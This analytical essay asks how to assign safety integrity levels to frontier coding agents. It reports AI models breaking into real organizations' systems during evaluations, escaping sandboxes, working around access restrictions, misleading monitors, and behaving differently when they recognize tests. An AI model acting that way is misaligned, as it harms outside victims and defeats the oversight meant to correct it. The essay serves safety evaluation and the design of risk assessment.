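Canada's departments grade one kind of decision at a time, but a frontier model can do thousands of jobs. Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model as a coding agent, which writes, runs and repairs software with little supervision. Its customers include a children's hospital, a restaurant chain and thousands of individual programmers. To assign the model an integrity level using IEEE's matrix, evaluators need to know the consequence of each possible failure and the likelihood of the operating state that contributes to it.

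### Three failures of a coding agent

The hospital asks the agent to tidy up the software that calculates drug doses. The agent introduces an error that makes the software read pounds as kilograms, but only when a nurse types in a child's weight by hand. A child who weighs 20 kilograms, or 44 pounds, then gets more than twice the right dose. The consequence is catastrophic because an overdose can kill. Nurses type in weights only when the electronic scale is offline, which happens occasionally, so the matrix gives level 4 or 3.

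Another customer wants to make a biological weapon. He has some training but keeps failing at one step, and he gets the agent to solve it by presenting the problem as part of a software project. The consequence is again catastrophic. Very few people want to make such a weapon, so the evaluators might call the operating state infrequent, which gives level 3. But the rarity of such customers offers little protection, because this one will keep rewording his request until the agent helps.

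The agent can also do damage that no customer wanted. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a test that needs a password the agent doesn't have, so it breaks into another company's server and takes one. The harm depends on what runs on that server. Breaking into a small shop's server is a nuisance, while crashing a hospital's computers could kill someone.

### How likely is a break-in?

The evaluators can draw on the four break-ins that Claude models committed during hacking tests accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three, in which a model was supposed to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional company's machines.

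Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name and broke into its database. It recognized that the company was real but carried on, and deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers get Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realized the company was not part of the exercise.

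In the fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed in September, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, making the exercise impossible. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test setup kept the session running. It eventually broke into an outside organization's machine and read one person's private information.

The known losses would probably count as marginal or critical on IEEE's scale. Their likelihood is much harder to pin down, because the published counts differ enormously:

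| What evaluators counted | Runs with harmful actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet (July review) | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| All the transcripts in Anthropic's wider search (September) | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| A UK AI Security Institute test of Mythos 5 with the internet left on | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's simulated version of the break-ins, with Mythos 5 | 82 percent of 150 | 4 in 5 |

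The wider search covered many transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking, and only about 9 million of the 481 million showed any sign of internet access. Anthropic's simulation, by contrast, used an automated tester that tried to bring out bad behavior. Evaluators who treat a break-in as critical and enter one of these rates directly into the matrix can get any level from 4 to 1, so a company could pick the rate that gives the level it wants.

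IEEE's columns grade the operating state, which helps a little. The dangerous state is one in which an agent can reach the internet but cannot finish its task by permitted means. Anthropic doesn't know how often this state arises in real use, and it thinks the behavior is unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack anything. But programmers routinely give coding agents internet access, and some of the agents' tasks will be impossible. Anthropic gave models ordinary software jobs that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox, a sealed environment for running code. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

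Milder cases have also turned up outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), meaning that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The cases had minimal impact, but they make "probable" a defensible rating for the state:

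| Failure | Consequence | Likelihood of the contributing state | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug dose | Catastrophic | Occasional | 4 or 3 |
| Help with a weapon | Catastrophic | Infrequent, ignoring that attackers seek it out | 3 |
| Break-in | Critical or catastrophic | Probable | 4 or 3 |

### Nearly every model lands at the top

All three failures get level 3 or 4, and so would almost any other failure that could kill someone, because even the rarest state in the matrix's top row gives level 3. Any general-purpose model that can write software can write a dose calculator, so nearly every frontier model has at least one potentially catastrophic failure. A system takes the highest level of any of its parts, so the whole model gets level 3 or 4, and so does a much weaker model from two years ago.

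The consequence scale also has no level above catastrophic, so one overdose and a pandemic get the same rating. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) points to another problem, that a general-purpose system could fail in several high-stakes fields at once. One widely used agent could put the same dosing error into ten hospitals' software, whereas a different programmer at each hospital would probably make different mistakes, and IEEE's matrix has no higher row for such a widespread failure.

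If everything gets the top integrity level, a company still knows that it has to take checking seriously, but not where to spend a limited budget.

### Repair one: rate the deployment

IEEE rates reused software "in the context of its actual use", so evaluators could rate each product that uses the model rather than the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue similarly in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", the opposite of what is needed. Under this approach, the hospital's dose software would be level 4 and the restaurant chain's menu page level 1. The hospital's checkers would read and test the agent's code as they would a human programmer's, and the model's developer would not have to prove that the agent never confuses pounds with kilograms.

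Railways already grade functions this way. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives examples from the Copenhagen Metro, where speed control has the strictest grade and door management has the next strictest. Railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical jobs such as detecting obstacles on the track. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes treating a control system as a black box and setting its level according to what would happen if it misbehaved, whether or not it contains AI.

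This repair works well for the dosing error, which the hospital can catch. It doesn't address the would-be weapon maker, who won't submit his project for rating, or the break-in, whose victims are outside the deployment. An agent that updates a restaurant's menu is a level 1 deployment, but if it has an internet connection, it can attack the same servers as an agent in a hospital.

### Repair two: rate the degree of control

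Instead of likelihood, the US military uses how much control software has over a hazard, so nobody has to estimate how often nurses type in a weight. The agent gets index 2 if it has several independent safeguards, with programmers reviewing its changes, automated tests checking the results and pharmacists confirming each dose. It gets index 1 if its changes go live without any of these.

For a break-in, the agent's control depends mostly on its network connection, its passwords and any monitor that can stop it. Evaluators can inspect all of these, but they have to inspect the real setup. The models in Anthropic's exercises were supposed to have no control over anything outside the simulation.

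They also have to test the monitor. Anthropic ran the incident transcripts through a monitor that reviews agents' work after the fact, and it flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. A different classifier, which blocks dangerous actions in the coding product Claude Code, would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 percent of the research model's.

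Control ratings are misleading when an agent helps someone with weapons. The agent would appear to have little control, because it only provides information and a person carries out every step. The military scheme counts a person who must act on the software's advice as a safeguard, but in this case the danger comes from that person.

### Repair three: rate each safety claim

Evaluators could instead grade the claims that a developer makes in its safety case. They would ask how much harm could follow if a claim were false and what else would prevent that harm. For the coding agent, the result might look like this:

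| Claim | If it is false | What else would prevent the harm | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent won't give a novice decisive help with a biological weapon | Many people could die | Account monitoring, perhaps too late | 4 |
| The test environment has no route to the internet | The agent could attack real organizations | The model's restraint and any monitors | 4 |
| The agent stops when it can't finish a task by permitted means | It may break rules or break into systems | Network limits and monitors | 3 |
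| The agent reports failed tests accurately | Faulty code may reach a product | The customer's own tests | 2 |
| The agent follows the customer's formatting rules | Somebody has to reformat the code | None needed | 1 |

These grades differ within a single model, so evaluators can use them to decide where to direct effort. A high level also doesn't have to mean a lot of work. Before each exercise, staff could check isolation by trying to reach an outside address from every machine. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

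The method can't grade a claim nobody has thought of. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted area. A list of claims drawn up at the start of 2026 might well have left this situation out. The developer also has a reason to leave out claims it can't support, so outsiders should review the list as well as the grades, much as the 737 MAX's hazard ratings needed independent review.

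This is the best of the three repairs for a developer because it covers misuse and break-ins as well as accidents. Customers would still need to rate their own deployments. The degree of control would help evaluators decide what other protection each claim has.

### How many clean tests a rare failure needs

A level 4 claim needs strong evidence, but tests provide surprisingly little when failures are rare. Suppose the developer claims that the agent breaks into outside systems in fewer than 1 task in 1,000. Evaluators give it *n* tasks and see no break-ins. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of this clean result is:

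(1 − *p*)^*n*

The evaluators want enough tasks that a clean result would be unlikely if the rate were as high as *p*. For 95 percent confidence, they set this chance to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the exact formula to decide when to stop testing. Statisticians call the approximation the "rule of three", and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits Clopper and Pearson (1934) and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic limits of this kind.

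The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. At 10 hours per task, with 100 copies of the agent working at once, the tests would take:

| Claimed failure rate | Clean tasks needed | Time with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 | 12 days |
| Below 0.000001 (1 in a million) | About 3 million | 34 years |

The result for 0.001 is feasible to obtain but not very reassuring. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, a rate just below 1 in 1,000 still allows almost 1,000 break-ins a day. A single failure during the tests also raises the number of tasks required from about 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, or roughly 4,700 for *p* = 0.001. If the developer retrains the model to fix the problem, the count starts again because the earlier tests were run on a different model.

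"95 percent confidence" means that a model with a failure rate of *p* or more would produce such a clean result at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean a 95 percent chance that the model is safe enough.

Small tests can show almost nothing about rare failures. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which a tool was meant to fail at preset rates. At the three lowest rates, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, none of the 90 batches of 50 trials contained a failure, so someone who saw only these results could have concluded that the tool never fails.

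### Shortcuts

Multiplying the failure rates of several protections seems to greatly reduce the number of tests needed to show a one-in-a-million risk. Suppose a break-in requires the agent to attempt it, the sandbox to leak and the monitor to miss it. If evaluators show that each happens less than 1 time in 100, they can multiply the three rates to get one in a million after about 900 tests instead of 3 million.

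The multiplication assumes that the protections fail independently. Mythos 5's reasoning shows how this assumption can be wrong, because the same false conclusion that led the model to attack also misled the monitor. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* points out that if failures can depend on one another in any way at all, testing the parts separately has no advantage over testing the whole system.

Statisticians have better shortcuts for some failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often. It then samples from that version and adjusts the results for how likely the original model was to give each answer. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) search a model's internal activity for rare failures instead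 of trying random inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small test sets to large numbers of real queries. Its better method was consistently more accurate with 1,000 test queries than with 100.

These methods could greatly reduce the testing needed, but only if they start with the right queries. An estimate for one kind of question is of little use in predicting how an agent will behave during a 30-hour job with thousands of actions.

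### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which is false when an attacker chooses the requests. Suppose 1 in 10,000 ways of wording a dangerous request gets past the safeguards. A random test of 3,000 wordings would find no failures about 74 percent of the time, but an attacker can keep trying until one wording works, then reuse it and post it online. The failure rate on random requests is therefore mostly irrelevant to misuse, so evaluators should report how much time and skill a successful attack took.

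Tests can also be unrepresentative even when no attacker is involved. Four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents came from the same exercise and ended with attacks on the same company, so they were hardly four independent pieces of evidence. A thousand clean runs of one exercise would be just as repetitive. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) calls for testing AI on inputs unlike its training data. This matters here because customers will eventually give the agent tasks that no evaluator imagined.

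A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best.

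Suppose the coding agent recognizes 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only about 300 of 3,000 clean tests show how it behaves when it thinks the task is real. By the rule of three, those 300 support a misbehavior rate below 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000. If the agent recognizes every test, the tests put no upper limit on that rate.

A model that recognizes a test does not always behave differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link a model's remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on behavior. In the scenarios of *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models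 very rarely mentioned being tested, though the researchers thought the models were probably sometimes aware of it without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports that suspicion, since it found internal activity that distinguished tests from real use in every model it examined.

In Anthropic's incidents, however, believing they were in a test made the models behave worse. In the simulated version, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, always after stating that their surroundings were fake. They were right, so the rate may overstate how often they would attack real systems. But Mythos 5 wrongly concluded the same thing during its real break-in. Test recognition can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, so evaluators can't correct for it just by adding a margin.

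Evaluators can try to measure whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators could use this technique only if the developer let them work with the model's internals.

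### The case against levels

Critics doubted risk matrices and integrity levels long before anyone applied them to AI. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same grade and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a matrix calls any chance above 10 percent "high" and puts losses from $1 million to $10 million in one category. An 11 percent chance of losing $1.1 million then outranks a 9 percent chance of losing $9 million, although its expected loss is about a seventh as large. Cox found that matrices can do worse than random guessing when the more severe events are the rarer ones, which is how many people picture the risks of frontier AI.

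Around 2000, two British safety specialists questioned integrity levels more directly. Felix Redmill warned that different standards derive their levels in different ways and that people mistake a level for a measure of achieved safety. John McDermid saw little evidence that the techniques required at higher levels produce lower failure rates. Levels from different industries aren't interchangeable either. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, the strictest level for cars corresponds to roughly one failure in 100 million hours, and the strictest for aircraft to one in a billion.

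NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody could confirm such rates for software by testing. By the rule of three, confirming a rate below one in a billion per hour requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. They also rejected combining separately written programs as a way to reach such rates, because experiments like Knight and Leveson's had shown that these programs don't fail independently.

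The usual reply is that integrity levels allocate effort and do not prove failure rates. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, for example, developers who meet all the level A objectives may not claim a failure rate on that basis. This is a good answer to Butler and Finelli, because a hospital can sensibly check its dose software more thoroughly than its menu software without knowing how often either will fail.

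It is a weaker answer to Cox, because a matrix that ranks risks wrongly also allocates effort wrongly. It doesn't fully answer McDermid either, because extra effort is only worthwhile if it finds problems. For frontier models, evaluators could at least record which tasks uncover serious faults and drop those that never do.

### Earlier attempts to grade AI

Some older standards mostly discourage using AI in dangerous jobs. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, does not recommend AI at level 2 or above on its four-level scale. Its entry on AI covers only AI that corrects faults, but the reasons behind it apply widely, since AI can make a design harder to understand, predict and test.

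In *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Simon Diemert and colleagues propose extending integrity levels to AI by combining the ordinary level with the complexity of the AI's task. A task is more complex when its inputs are more varied and the right output is less fixed in advance. The combined level determines how developers should build and check the AI. This makes sense for a network that reads speed limit signs, which should get less scrutiny than one that steers through a crowd. But a coding agent accepts almost any text and can solve most problems in many ways, so it would score near the maximum on both measures, and the levels would again fail to distinguish between cases.

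The international standards bodies ISO and IEC took another approach in technical report TR 5469 (2024), which classifies AI by its role, such as making safety decisions or only helping engineers develop a system, and by how well existing safety methods can handle the technology. Developers can follow existing standards for one class of technology, identify the properties it needs and find new ways to show them for a second, and do neither for a third. *AI and Functional Safety* (2024), a set of slides for safety engineers, accordingly lists AI classes alongside integrity levels among the things to specify.

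The last class is useful for frontier models because it lets evaluators conclude that no available set of checks is enough. IEEE's table gives a list of tasks for every level, and a company that completes its list may feel entitled to go ahead.

### An illustrative set of levels

The table below is an untested illustration, not an existing standard. It grades safety claims, and each level includes the tasks of the levels below it. An independent reviewer would have to approve the list of claims and their levels before testing starts. If the evaluators couldn't complete the tasks for a claim, or had no convincing way to test it, the developer would have to treat the claim as false and rely on other protections or delay the release.

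| Level of the claim | Minimum evaluation tasks | Minimum independence |
|---|---|---|
| **1**: a false claim would cause inconvenience | Test ordinary tasks and record the results | The developer's own team |
| **2**: a false claim could cause moderate harm that others would probably catch | Test unusual tasks; report the number of trials and the highest failure rate they allow; have people read a sample of transcripts | Employees who did not build the feature and report to a different manager |
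| **3**: a false claim could cause serious harm | Include impossible tasks and skilled attacks; measure test recognition; plant violations to test the monitors; repeat the work after significant changes | An outside organization that chooses its own tests and reports to the board without the developer's approval |
| **4**: a false claim could cause deaths or widespread damage | Inspect the real network and permissions; test without safeguards and examine the model's internal activity; look for missing claims; have a second team repeat part of the work; finish before release | An outside organization that someone other than the developer pays, and that can publish its main findings |
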